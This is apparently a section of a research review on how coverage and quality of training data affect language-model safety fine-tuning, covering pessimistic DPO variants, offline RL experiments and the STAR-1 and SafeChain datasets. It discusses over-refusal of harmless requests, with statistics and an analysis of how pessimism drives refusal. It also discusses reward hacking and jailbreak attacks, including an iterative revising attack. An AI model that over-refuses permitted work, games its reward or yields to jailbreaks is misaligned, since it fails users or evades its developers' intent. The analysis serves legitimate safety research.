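Online training has a coverage problem of its own, because it can only reward answers that the model actually writes. If a model gives a careful, well-explained refusal once in 1,000 answers, and training draws 16 answers to each prompt, only about 1.6% of those groups will include one. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, study how much probability a model already gives to good responses before this stage begins. They define the coverage profile

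$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)=\Pr_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right],$$

where $\pi$ is a source of good answers, $\hat\pi$ is the model, and the probability also averages over prompts. The profile is the share of good answers that the model gives at least $N$ times too rarely, so lower is better.

The usual measure of a model at this stage is cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability it gives to the target answers, which is also what SFT minimizes. This measure can mislead. For example, suppose two prompts, one easy and one hard, are equally common and each has one good answer. Model X gives the good answer 90% of the time on the easy prompt and 0.1% of the time on the hard one. Model Y gives it 3% of the time on both.

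| Model | Cross-entropy | Success with one attempt | Success with 100 attempts | Coverage profile at N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3.51 | 45% | 55% | 0.5 |
| Y | 3.51 | 3% | 95% | 0 |

The two models have the same cross-entropy, but Y is much better if you can draw 100 answers and pick out the good one. If Y's probabilities fell to 2.5%, its cross-entropy would be worse than the other model's, but it would still succeed 92% of the time. Cross-entropy is an average, so excellent performance on easy prompts can offset near-total failure on hard ones, whereas the coverage profile counts those failures.

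Missing examples can distort cross-entropy even more. Suppose one good answer in 1,000 is of a rare kind and the training sample misses it. A simple model that copies the observed frequencies would give that kind zero probability, so the model's cross-entropy would be infinite even though it misses only 0.1% of good answers. Long answers also distort cross-entropy, because small errors add up over the tokens. When Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph-reasoning task, the KL divergence from the data grew in proportion to answer length, while the coverage profile did not depend on length. They also prove that training on next-token prediction improves coverage faster than it improves cross-entropy, and their general bound does not depend explicitly on length.

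Best-of-N sampling draws $N$ answers and keeps the best. Chen and colleagues prove that it works well if and only if the model has a good coverage profile. In their experiments, KL divergence kept improving through training while coverage sometimes got worse, and coverage predicted success better for large $N$. A developer who picks the checkpoint with the lowest cross-entropy may therefore start the next stage from the wrong model.

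The link to reinforcement learning is less direct. Chen and colleagues rely on earlier findings that Best-of-N results strongly indicate how well a model will do after reinforcement learning, and they say the minimal conditions for reinforcement learning to succeed are unknown. A program could also check the answers in their task, whereas a judge of refusals makes mistakes.

If the principle carries over to safety, the initial SFT examples only need to make the model respond well often enough for later training to find and reward the good responses. A few excellent examples might do that for familiar requests, but the model would need enough coverage on every kind of request that matters. Repeated sampling also helps an attacker, who can ask many times and keep the most harmful answer.

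### Pessimism in preference training

The lower-confidence-bound rule penalizes an action more the fewer times it appears in the record. A language model's developer can't count answers this way, because almost every answer is new. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) points out that both DPO and ordinary reinforcement learning from preferences treat the estimated reward as if it were exact. This invites reward hacking, in which a model gets higher scores by exploiting errors in the estimate while its answers get no better, or get worse.

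The KL penalty is the most common protection. It discourages answers that the reference model rarely gives, which are the ones the data cover poorly. But the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the change in probability. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the best policy under the penalty can give an answer up to $e^{10}$ (about 22,000) times as often as the reference model. Song and colleagues conjecture that the KL penalty is too weak to give online training a guarantee based on single-policy coverage.

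Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, replace the logarithm with the ratio itself. (This is a different group from the one behind *Safety Tax*.) The average ratio over a policy's own answers,

$$C^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

is a version of the concentrability coefficient that uses an average where the earlier one used a maximum. It is also the chi-squared divergence, another measure of the distance between two distributions, up to a shift and a scale. A reward model's typical error on a policy's answers is at most about $\sqrt{C^{\pi}}$ times its error on the reference model's answers. A penalty based on $C^{\pi}$ can therefore cover the likely error, as the penalty in the lower-confidence-bound rule does. With the same rewards and the same $\beta$ as before, the cap on the increase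 in probability falls from about 22,000 to about 11.

The method needs only a small change to DPO. Where DPO has $\log z$, with $z$ as the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, chi-squared preference optimization has

$$\phi(z)=z+\log z.$$

It also clips extreme values. The added $z$ makes large increases in probability expensive.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues illustrate the difference with four possible answers. The reference model gives a decent answer, worth 0.5, half of the time. Two others are very rare, one worth 1 and the other worth 0. The last is common and worth 0. If neither rare answer appears in the data, nothing shows which one is good, and the estimated reward may be higher for the wrong one. Suppose this happens, each rare answer has a reference probability of 1 in 2,000, and $\beta$ is 0.05. DPO then gives the worthless rare answer 96% of the time. The chi-squared version gives it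 0.5% of the time and the decent answer 99% of the time. Raising $\beta$ to 0.15 would bring DPO back to the decent answer 94% of the time, but the researchers construct a harder case in which no value of $\beta$ works well for DPO.

The chi-squared method has a proven single-policy guarantee. Adding an SFT term to DPO is simpler, but it doesn't give this guarantee without a convexity condition, which language models don't satisfy. In summarization tests with a 1-billion-parameter model, the two methods performed about equally under standard settings, with win rates of 56.5% for the chi-squared method and 55.8% for DPO. After four passes through the data, the rates were 48% and 38%. With four passes and a tenth of the usual $\beta$, they were 52% and 0.5%. The chi-squared method mainly helps when a developer trains for too long or with too little regularization.

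The guarantee depends on each answer having one underlying score that explains all the preferences. Huang, Zhan and colleagues also prove that single-policy coverage isn't enough for any method if labelers can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Safety judgments may come close to such cycles when some labelers care more about helpfulness and others about harm.

Another approach measures uncertainty by how much reward models disagree. A developer trains several on different parts of the data and uses the lowest score each answer receives. Suppose three models score one answer 0.90, 0.85 and 0.20, and another 0.60, 0.62 and 0.58. The first answer has the higher average, 0.65 against 0.60, but the second is the cautious choice because its lowest score is 0.58 rather than 0.20.

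Barla and colleagues apply this idea without separate reward models. They train several DPO-style models on separate parts of the data and base each answer's probability on the model that rates it lowest. For problems with a finite list of prompts and answers, they prove a single-policy guarantee that does not require knowing how the answers in the data were produced. The method also did better than standard DPO with models of 7 to 34 billion parameters. Its weakness is that models that start from the same weights and learn from parts of one dataset may all make the same mistake about a kind of answer the dataset lacks.

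Other variants apply the caution elsewhere. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the reward model to score cautiously, and warns that too much pessimism causes good policies to be undervalued and excluded. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) combines a chi-squared penalty with data that include answer ratings, and also obtains a single-policy guarantee.

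### Stricter offline training and later reward hacking

Developers often follow offline training with online training. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report that the most cautious offline training led to the most reward hacking in the online stage. They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO at $\beta$ values of 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38, where a higher value means more cautious training. They then trained each version online to raise its average score from three smaller reward models, and tracked its accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems. Their measure of reward hacking adds up how far the score runs ahead of accuracy, with each taken relative to its starting value. It came to 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8, in order of increasing $\beta$.

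The paper argues that strict training narrows the range of a model's answers and so moves them away from the reward models' training data, to where the reward models' errors are easier to exploit. Its own measurements mostly contradict this. The variety of the model's word choices, measured by entropy, was almost the same in all three versions (0.81 to 0.82), and the strictest version's answers were closer to the reward models' training data. Only the disagreement among the reward models rose as expected, from 1.80 to 2.09. The paper also states that entropy cannot rise with $\beta$, but its proof shows that entropy cannot fall.

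The experiment has other problems. The online penalty also increased with $\beta$, so the versions differed in both stages of training, and the result can't isolate the effect of the offline stage. The hacking measure counts only the periods when the score is ahead of accuracy. For most of the run the score was behind, and in the least strict version the gap reached about minus 3 million, probably because the calculation divided by a starting value near zero. The order of the results across the three settings is weak evidence, because there are no error bars and three random numbers fall in increasing order one time in six.

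The study therefore gives little reason to believe that strict offline training causes reward hacking, though the theory doesn't rule it out. The guarantees for pessimism cover a policy learned from a fixed dataset, but not a later stage that optimizes a different reward estimate. Sahoo and colleagues measured the disagreement among their reward models but did not subtract it from the score, so the online stage was not pessimistic. A developer who wants the protection of pessimism needs to apply it in every stage that optimizes a reward estimate.

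### Refusal as the cautious action

It is tempting to think of refusal as what a pessimistic learner would do when it is unsure. The following illustration uses invented values to test that idea. Let refusing be worth 0, helping a harmless user 1, and helping a harmful one −10. If the chance that a request is harmful is $p$, answering is worth

$$(1-p)\times 1+p\times(-10)=1-11p.$$

At an estimated 5% chance of harm, answering is worth 0.45, so it is better than refusing. A pessimistic learner would use a cautious upper estimate of the chance of harm. If that estimate were 15%, answering would be worth −0.65, and the learner would refuse. The learner switches from answering to refusing when the estimate it uses reaches about 9%.

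The gap between the two estimates narrows with more data. If 5% of about 150 labeled requests are harmful, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit of 15% on the harmful share at 95% confidence. With about 900 requests and the same share of harmful ones, the upper limit would drop to 9%, and the learner would begin to answer. Until then it would refuse every request of this kind, although about 95% of them were harmless. Too little data would therefore cause over-refusal, especially on rare topics and in languages with few examples. A kind of request with no examples at all would have an upper limit of 100%, so the learner would always refuse it.

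The outcome also depends on giving refusal a value of 0, as a developer who never measures over-refusal in effect does. If refusing a harmless user were instead worth −1, refusing at a 15% chance of harm would be worth −0.85. Answering would then be better, at −0.65, even under the cautious estimate.

Plain SFT makes no such calculation. Its loss has no rewards, no count of similar examples and no estimate of the chance of harm. A model trained this way may refuse an unfamiliar request because it resembles refused examples, or comply because it resembles answered ones. A pessimistic learner would refuse more often as requests became stranger. Real models often do the reverse, since many jailbreaks work by making a harmful request look unusual. Models also over-refuse benign requests that look like harmful ones, even though the wording is close to the training data, where a pessimistic learner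 would be less cautious.

KL and chi-squared penalties pull the trained model back toward whatever the reference model does. If the reference model has learned to follow instructions but not to refuse, these penalties favor compliance, and a stronger penalty would make refusals harder to learn. Pessimism favors refusal only if the reference model already refuses or the developer assigns uncertain answers a low reward.

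### Prompts outside the training distribution

Like the earlier theorems, these take the distribution of prompts as given. Song and colleagues, like Huang, Zhan and colleagues, draw training and evaluation prompts from one fixed source, and their coverage ratios compare only the answers to those prompts. Chen and colleagues assume the same prompts before and after later training, but say an extra coefficient could account for a mismatch. For longer interactions, Jiang and Xie similarly assume that the distribution of starting situations is known.

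The coefficient for a single exchange has one factor for prompt coverage and another for the quality of the recorded answers. The language-model results in effect set the prompt factor to 1. They can help a developer choose which answers to collect for a given prompt, or how to train on them, but they can't show whether another thousand prompts would help more than better answers to the existing ones.

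Ordinary use can make the missing factor large. If one kind of request makes up 1 in 10,000 training prompts but 5% of requests after a product launch, the ratio is 500. Attackers are a harder problem. If a theorem guarantees that a model's average loss is at most 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, the model could still fail completely on a kind of prompt that makes up 0.1% of the training distribution. An ordinary user would see the failure about once in 1,000 requests, but an attacker who discovers it can send that kind of prompt every time.

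Online training doesn't remove this difficulty by itself, because it produces new answers to prompts the developer has already collected. The developer can add new prompts without writing answers, which makes prompt coverage easier to expand. But the reward model must then score answers to requests unlike those it was trained on, and the bounds on its error no longer apply.

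## Experiments on expert and broad data in games and control tasks

Researchers can directly compare expert and broad data in simulated robotics and video games, because they can choose the training data and then count how often the trained policy succeeds. In *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) used a simulated robot arm that had to open a drawer and pick up the object inside. In two harder versions, the arm first had to clear something that blocked the drawer.

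The expert data consisted of 5,000 successful attempts by a nearly perfect script. The noisy data consisted of 5,000 attempts, including failures, by the same script with noise added. The noisy script handled the drawers correctly only 40–50% of the time. Policies were then trained by imitation learning or by conservative Q-learning (CQL), an offline method that uses the recorded rewards and gives low values to actions the data don't support.

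| Task | Imitation, expert data | CQL, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer, grasp object | 33.2% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| Close another drawer first | 17.4% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Move an obstacle first | 14.5% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

Even with 5,000 flawless demonstrations, imitation succeeded no more than a third of the time. A small error can take the arm to a position that the expert never reached, and expert data do not show how to recover from there. Noisy data include many such positions and the results of good and bad moves from them. Switching from imitation to CQL on the same expert data raised the success rate by 9 to 32 percentage points, and then switching to noisy data raised it by another 41 to 62.

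Without careful tuning, CQL did no better than imitation overall on the expert data. On human demonstrations of four tasks for a simulated hand, even tuned CQL ranged from 7 points below imitation to 7 points above it.

The advantage of noisy data was less consistent in Atari games, where half of the noisy data came from a trained agent and half from the early, mostly random stage of its training. CQL trained on this mixture beat imitation learning on an equal amount of expert data in five of seven games, but did worse in Pong and Q*bert.

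### When rewards make up for imperfect data

Kumar and colleagues also prove bounds for tasks with many steps. They assume that the total reward for one attempt is at most 1, as when a robot simply succeeds or fails. Write $H$ for the effective number of steps, $S$ for the number of situations, $N$ for the number of recorded steps and $C^{\star}$ for the concentrability coefficient of the best policy. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the loss from imitation is at most

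$$\frac{(C^{\star}-1)H}{2}+\frac{SH}{N},$$

and the loss from a pessimistic method is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{C^{\star}SH}{N}}+\frac{C^{\star}SH}{N}.$$

With 50 situations, 20 steps, 100,000 records and perfect expert data, the bound is 0.01 for imitation and 0.11 for the pessimistic method. Raising $C^{\star}$ from 1 to 1.05 increases the imitation bound to 0.51 but leaves the pessimistic method's bound at about 0.11. More data of the same kind would lower the imitation bound only slightly, because its first term does not depend on $N$.

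When the data match the best policy exactly, no method can improve on imitation in the worst case. But $C^{\star}$ can exceed 1 even if the expert never makes a mistake, for example when attempts start from different places in training than in use.

In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot had to reach a fixed goal in a maze. The two datasets were the same size and came from the same expert, but one contained attempts from a single starting point and the other from points all over the maze. In the medium-sized maze, the varied starts raised tuned CQL's success rate from 56% to 67%, but imitation's only from 53% to 55%. In the large maze, no combination got much above 5%. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to adding prompts without changing the quality of the answers. The varied starts mainly helped CQL, which used rewards, although the uncertainty is large with only three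 runs per setting.

The theory also gives a weak reason to prefer noisy data for long tasks, though the robot-arm results are much better evidence. Kumar and colleagues show that if the data contain enough examples of everything the best policy does often, the pessimistic method's bound can grow with $\sqrt{H}$, whereas the bound for imitation grows with $H$. But the total reward is at most 1 and $\sqrt{H}$ is never below 1, so a bound of that size guarantees nothing.

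### Critical states and harmful requests

In many tasks, many actions work well at most moments. A robot crossing a wide room can take many paths, but it has to steer precisely through a narrow doorway. Kumar and colleagues call the doorway a critical state. They define a state as non-critical if a large set of actions is nearly as good as the best one and all the others are clearly worse. They prove that offline reinforcement learning can match or beat imitation on near-expert data if there is only about one critical state per attempt. The proof assumes that the data includes every action several times in every situation. Offline reinforcement learning gains its advantage in the non-critical states, where it can quickly learn from rewards which actions are good enough. The two methods do equally well at the critical states.

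A plainly harmful request may be a non-critical state under the formal definition, even though a wrong answer can do serious damage. A model can decline to explain how to build a bomb in thousands of acceptable ways, and the unacceptable answers are clearly worse.

Borderline requests fit the definition better. A question about the dangerous dose of a common painkiller might come from a worried parent or from someone at risk of self-harm. Refusing outright would fail the parent, and giving only the number could endanger the other person, so few answers are good. If the analogy holds, a developer should spend the most effort per answer on requests like this, including harmful and benign requests that are hard to tell apart.

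The proof also requires critical states to be rare under every policy, and attackers can break that condition by sending only difficult requests. Their conversations would be more like the cliff walk, a grid world where one wrong step at any point ends the attempt. Kumar and colleagues give the cliff walk as an example that lacks the structure their argument needs.

### Errors in new situations

Broad data could teach a policy to choose better in familiar situations, or it could make more situations familiar. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, found that the second effect often matters more. They took policies trained offline on six maze, kitchen and robot-hand tasks and let them continue to learn by acting. Throughout, they compared each policy's actions with an expert's in three sets of situations: the training data, held-out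 data from the same source, and the situations the policy itself reached when it acted.

In many of the tasks, further training reduced errors only in situations the policy reached by itself. Errors on the training and held-out data often stayed flat even as performance improved, so a developer who checked only held-out examples from the original dataset would have seen no progress.

Park and colleagues then tested the choice between coverage and quality more directly. They added different amounts of noise to an expert's actions in a large maze and in a task that involved turning a pen with a robot hand. More noise made the actions worse but widened the range of situations in the data. Across eight runs per setting, performance generally improved as the range widened. They recommend choosing coverage over quality, particularly around the situations a good policy is likely to meet, which is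 a much narrower aim than covering everything.

The benefit depended on how the method used the data. One common rule copies recorded actions but gives more weight to those with higher estimated value. Another moves the policy's actions directly toward higher estimated value, with a penalty for departing from the data. On data from a simulated walker that had explored without a goal, the first rule scored 99 and the second 191, averaged over different amounts of data. The second rule did about as well as the first or better in 15 of 16 comparisons.

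Weighted copying resembles SFT with extra weight on highly rated answers. Because every weight is positive, training can still make a poor answer more likely. This is a reason to doubt that SFT would get the full benefit of broad, mixed-quality data. However, Park and colleagues tested the rules only on continuous actions, such as the force at a robot's joint, and caution that the result may not apply to discrete choices such as tokens.

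Representing the same data differently can also improve behavior in new situations. In another maze experiment, Park and colleagues re-encoded the robot's position without adding or removing any information. Imitation then performed much better, although its training and held-out errors hardly changed. The same safety data could likewise work well on one language model and badly on another.

### Safe behavior from wrong rewards

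Narrow data can have an advantage if the developer can't measure rewards accurately. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained agents after setting every reward to zero, replacing it with a random number, or reversing its sign. Many agents still performed well.

The clearest results came from the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to move forward without falling over. In one dataset, the recorded attempts lasted an average of 457 steps out of a possible 1,000, and a policy trained to imitate them lasted 541. ATAC, a pessimistic method, lasted at least 997 steps whichever of the three wrong rewards it was trained with, but 840 with the correct reward and otherwise identical data.

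This happens because a pessimistic method assigns a low value to futures that the data doesn't cover. In the hopper data, attempts end when the robot falls, so long attempts are mostly good ones. A policy trained to stay within the recorded situations will therefore tend to keep the robot upright, whatever the rewards are. Li and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct. They had to delete the recorded moments of falling from the data with wrong rewards, because otherwise a fallen robot would have counted as a familiar situation.

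Their theorem has three main conditions. The method must be pessimistic enough, and the data must include what the best policy does. The data must also have a positive bias, meaning that any policy that stays within the data and scores well on the wrong reward also does well on the true one. For safety alone, it is enough that the data contain only safe situations and that some safe policy can stay within those situations.

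The protection fails when these conditions don't hold. IQL, a method without explicit pessimism, kept the hopper up for only 539 to 631 steps with the wrong rewards. On datasets from many different policies, the wrong rewards generally led to worse performance than the true one, because agents could stay within the data in many ways, not all of them good. In a running task where every attempt lasts equally long, agents with wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation. Li and colleagues picked each agent's settings using its true score, so a developer without the true reward might get worse results.

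These findings are compatible with those of Park and colleagues, whose agents had correct rewards. Broad data give a learner more to choose from, which helps if the rewards are accurate and hurts if they aren't. A developer whose safety ratings are as unreliable as those in BeaverTails has some reason to remove bad answers rather than rely on the model to learn which ones to avoid.

Li and colleagues suggest that learning from good examples alone could be useful where collecting bad ones, such as hateful speech, is unethical. But a language model benefits from this only if training keeps it close to the good examples, and the usual KL penalty keeps it close to the reference model instead. Pessimism can also preserve social biases in the data, and Li and colleagues warn that changing the rewards would not easily correct them.

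### Learning a boundary from safe examples

A dataset can contain only safe situations and still lead a policy into danger. Suppose a supervisor stops a robot just before it hits a wall. Every recorded moment is safe, but in the last few the robot is already moving too fast to stop. In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) call such states safe but infeasible, because no action can prevent a violation. The data doesn't distinguish them from states that really are safe.

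Their method, PROCO, gets the missing information from a written description of the safety rule. A language model turns this description into a program that labels states as safe or unsafe, with instructions to err on the side of caution. PROCO checks that the program catches all of up to 100 unsafe examples and doesn't flag too much of the safe data. It also learns from the data how the robot moves. It then simulates short continuations of recorded moments, with noise added to the actions, and uses the simulations that end in a violation to learn which states lead to violations.

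Xue and colleagues removed all violations from the data for 17 navigation and speed-limit tasks. They counted a policy as safe on a task if its average violation score was no higher than a fixed limit.

| Method | Safe tasks, alone | Safe tasks, with PROCO | Average reward, alone | Average reward, with PROCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0 of 17 | 15 of 17 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| CAPS | 1 of 17 | 12 of 17 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
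| LSPC | 2 of 17 | 8 of 17 | 0.38 | 0.19 |

Adding PROCO to FISOR reduced the average cost from 10.7 to 0.6 times the limit. Imitating the safe data was unsafe on every task, with an average cost of 4.4 times the limit. However, adding PROCO made CAPS and LSPC unsafe on one walking task where both were safe without it.

Li and colleagues also removed unsafe steps from data for similar tasks, and their results seem to contradict this only because their safety limit was looser. They allowed a total cost of 34.29, while the limit for PROCO was 10. ATAC met the looser limit on nine of 16 tasks, counting one exactly at the limit, compared with seven for the best specialized safety method on each task. Its lowest cost was about 17, so it would have exceeded the stricter limit on all 16. Filtering the data therefore reduced violations to a moderate level in their experiment, but didn't come close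 to eliminating them.

The simulated violations were important to PROCO's success. Safety dropped significantly when Xue and colleagues only relabeled the existing data without simulating violations. Safety was also poor when they omitted the checks on the program or the instruction to be cautious. PROCO's advantage shrank as they put real violations back into the data, and with the full set the advantage became a trade-off between safety and reward.

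For a language model, the equivalent of a safe but infeasible state might be a conversation in which the model has answered nine harmless questions about a chemical process. Those answers may already contain most of what a harmful tenth request needs, so refusing that request would come too late. If reviewers judge each answer separately, all nine could enter the training set as good examples. The problem would show up in the data only if some conversations ended badly or the labels took account of where a conversation was going.

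Unsafe text is much easier to produce than robot crashes, so a developer can often include unsafe conversations in the training data. How the developer uses them matters, though. PROCO's cautious boundary reduced its reward, and a chatbot that learned an equally cautious one would probably refuse many harmless requests.

### What carries over to language models

These experiments show that expert data are not always better than noisy data, and that wider coverage is not always better than narrow coverage. They also identify mechanisms that may occur in language models, such as a policy's errors leading it into situations missing from its training data. They do not establish how large these effects would be in language models.

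The case for noisy data is strongest when errors accumulate over many steps. In a single exchange, $H$ is 1, so at $C^{\star}=1.05$ the part of the imitation bound that more data can't remove falls from 0.5 to 0.025. A model that works as an agent for hours is much more like the robot arm. A single answer is also somewhat like it if each token counts as a step, because a model that begins to comply with a harmful request may continue from a partial answer that appears in no refusal in its training data.

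In most of these experiments, noise both takes the robot to new situations, which is like adding prompts, and adds worse actions to the data, which is like adding bad answers. The benefit could come from either, so the robot-arm result doesn't show that a developer should collect more prompts, or that bad answers are useful in themselves. The maze experiment with varied starts separates the two effects, but it covers only one kind of task.

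The simulators also supply exact rewards, and nobody is searching for situations in which the policy fails. Most of the policies learn only from the dataset, whereas a language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about crime, medicine and chemistry. It might therefore need far fewer examples to recognize a new kind of harmful request, but it might also be able to comply with one in many more ways. A developer cannot use results from simulated control to work out how many extra prompts are worth one better answer.

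## Experiments comparing small curated safety sets with large or varied ones

Researchers can compare coverage with quality by fine-tuning copies of one model on different safety sets and giving every copy the same test. Small sets often do better. But the sets usually differ in more than one way, and researchers usually draw the small one from a much larger pool.

### From 529,816 prompts to 1,000

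To make STAR-1, a set of 1,000 examples for reasoning models, Wang and colleagues first gathered a varied pool of prompts from 18 sources. The pool covered the eight categories of harm they had defined: harassment and hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm, crime, misinformation, privacy violations and intellectual-property violations.

Most of the 529,816 prompts repeated one another. Wang and colleagues removed prompts that shared a run of five to eight words with another prompt, then those with very similar vocabulary, and finally those with very similar meaning. They also removed prompts that were too similar to their planned test questions. This left 40,961 prompts, or 8% of the original pool.

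GPT-4o sorted the prompts into the eight categories and put those that fit none of them into a ninth group. This group contained harmless prompts and prompts on which people disagree, such as those about controversial political topics. Wang and colleagues left it out because they wanted only requests that nearly everyone considers harmful. A model therefore learns little from STAR-1 about borderline requests, for which good answers are hardest to write.

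GPT-4o later graded DeepSeek-R1's answers from 0 to 10 on three criteria: whether the reasoning and answer were safe and helpful, whether they applied only the relevant rules of the safety policy, and whether the reasoning was logical and agreed with the answer. To balance the 2,368 examples with three perfect scores, the researchers gave each one a discard score,

$$P_{\text{discard}} = p_s \times p_c,$$

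where $p_s$ is the share of the set that comes from the same source and $p_c$ is the share in the same category. The score was zero unless both shares were above average. If one source supplied 30% of the examples and one category made up 25%, an example in both would score 0.075. It would go before an example with shares of 20% and 15%, which would score 0.03. The researchers repeatedly removed the example with the highest score until 1,000 remained. The final set was still somewhat uneven, because some categories had few perfect examples to begin with, but it was much more balanced than the pool of 40,961.

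### High scores, medium scores and SafeChain

To test whether the grading mattered, Wang and colleagues chose another 1,000 examples, with an average score of 7.7, from the same pool. They also trained models on SafeChain, an earlier safety set for reasoning models (*SafeChain*, 2025). Its makers drew 50,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a larger synthetic dataset, and had a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 answer each prompt five times. They kept a prompt only if a safety classifier approved all five answers, then picked one of the five at random. This left 40,000 examples.

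The table gives the share of safe answers, averaged over models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The middle column combines toxic messages from real users with a set of jailbreaks.

| Training data | Direct harmful requests | Real messages and jailbreaks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety set | 27.6% | 53.6% | 40.6% |
| SafeChain, random 1,000 | 58.5% | 74.7% | 66.6% |
| SafeChain, all 40,000 | 64.2% | 77.7% | 71.0% |
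| STAR-1 pool, 1,000 with medium scores | 84.8% | 75.1% | 79.9% |
| STAR-1, 1,000 with perfect scores | 96.6% | 87.0% | 91.8% |

Training on the high-scoring examples instead of the medium-scoring ones raised the average by 11.9 points, with about the same gain on both kinds of test. This comparison comes closest to isolating quality, because the two sets were the same size and came from the same pool, with answers written by the same model. However, Wang and colleagues do not say that they balanced the medium-scoring set across sources and categories. Selecting examples by score also changed which prompts were included, not just which answers. DeepSeek-R1 probably gets perfect scores most often on clear-cut requests, and some of the benefit may come from training on those requests.

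The two SafeChain rows isolate the amount of data. Forty times as many examples raised the average by only 4.4 points.

The gap of about 21 points between STAR-1 and the full SafeChain set is harder to interpret because the sets differ in several ways. Their prompts came from different sources, different models wrote the answers, and only STAR-1's reasoning cites written rules. SafeChain's filter also discarded any prompt that drew even one unsafe answer in five, so it probably removed many of the hardest prompts. The gap combines the effects of all these differences, so a developer can't use it to work out how many ordinary examples one excellent example can replace.

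Prompt coverage seems to have mattered too. On the toxic messages from real users, the full SafeChain set beat the medium-scoring set by about 85% to 78%, although it did far worse on direct requests. SafeChain's prompts may have looked more like the test messages, because many of WildJailbreak's jailbreak tactics came from real conversations, including some from the collection behind this test.

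Wang and colleagues also kept STAR-1's prompts and final answers but removed the reasoning. This lowered average safety from 92.7% to 74.3% for three reasoning models but raised it from 93.1% to 96.7% for three ordinary chat models. The same answer can be better or worse training data depending on the model, so a score based on the text alone is an incomplete measure of quality.

### An independent test of STAR-1

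Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, tested the released STAR-1 models on 50 harmful questions. They asked each question plainly, in a persuasive rewording, and through an attack in which another model keeps revising the request after seeing the answers. They measured over-refusal on 150 harmless prompts from XSTest. The table compares STAR-1 with RealSafe, a larger safety set for reasoning models, and with Zhang and colleagues' own set. Attack success is the average over the three forms of each question.

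| Safety data | Harmful prompts in training | Attack success, 7B | Over-refusal, 7B | Attack success, 32B | Over-refusal, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 63.3% | 0.8% | 52.0% | 2.0% |
| STAR-1 | 1,000 | 18.7% | 34.0% | 19.3% | 12.4% |
| RealSafe | 15,000 | 3.3% | 36.0% | 5.3% | 16.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues' set | 1,000 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 3.3% | 7.3% |

On plain questions, the STAR-1 models did as well as their makers reported. The 7B model's rate of harmful answers fell from 60% before training to zero. But the revising attack succeeded on 42% of the questions with the 7B model and 46% with the 32B model. Training on STAR-1's small set taught the models to refuse plain harmful questions much more reliably than disguised ones.

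The 34% over-refusal rate is close to the result of a check by Wang and colleagues, in which two STAR-1 models wrongly refused about 31% of harmless XSTest prompts on average. Wang and colleagues later reduced this rate by adding harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones to the training data. Their main results cover safety and reasoning ability, so a developer who read only those would miss a serious over-refusal problem.

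Models trained on RealSafe resisted attacks much better than models trained on STAR-1, with about the same over-refusal. With the 7B model, 28 of 150 attacks succeeded after training on STAR-1 and 5 after training on RealSafe. RealSafe has 15 times as many examples, but its prompts and answer style also differ, so its size may not be the reason.

Zhang and colleagues had an advantage on over-refusal because their training data also included 100 harmless prompts from XSTest, separate from the 150 used for testing. The difference between 6.7% and 34.0% therefore overstates how much better their method would do on harmless requests in general.

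Their result on attacks is more interesting because their harmful examples covered few subjects. They combined each of 200 questions with 20 jailbreak templates, so a sample of 1,000 contained about five versions of each question, whereas STAR-1 contains 1,000 separate requests. Against attacks that use familiar kinds of harmful questions, variety in framing may help more than variety in subject, although the answers in the two sets also differed.

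### Better and worse answers to one pool of prompts

The main experiments by Zhang and colleagues come closer to isolating answer quality, since every version of their data draws on the same 4,000 combinations of question and template. In one version, DeepSeek-R1 answered the prompts with no special instruction. In another, the instruction told it to look for risks first, refuse a harmful request at once, and not consider other ways of fulfilling it. A classifier made for reasoning models removed unsafe answers from both versions, and the researchers sampled 1,000 from each. (The classifier did not remove the same prompts each time, so the final sets were not perfectly matched.)

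Averaged over four models, the revising attack succeeded 63.0% of the time after training on the ordinary answers and 13.0% after training on the instructed ones. Over-refusal rose from about 2% to 7.5%. Both sets had passed the same safety check, so a safe answer can evidently still be a poor training example.

The researchers traced much of the problem to a pattern they call weak vacillation. In these examples, the reasoning firmly rejects the harmful request but considers going along with something harmless-looking around it, such as a role the user asked the model to play. The safety filter increased the share of such examples from 33% to 66% because it removed other kinds of bad reasoning and left this one.

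They then trained a 7B model on sets of 250 examples each. Removing all the flaws except weak vacillation brought no improvement, but removing that too cut attack success from 45% to 21%. Only 6.6% of the original answers were free of all the flaws, so giving DeepSeek-R1 better instructions was much more efficient than filtering.

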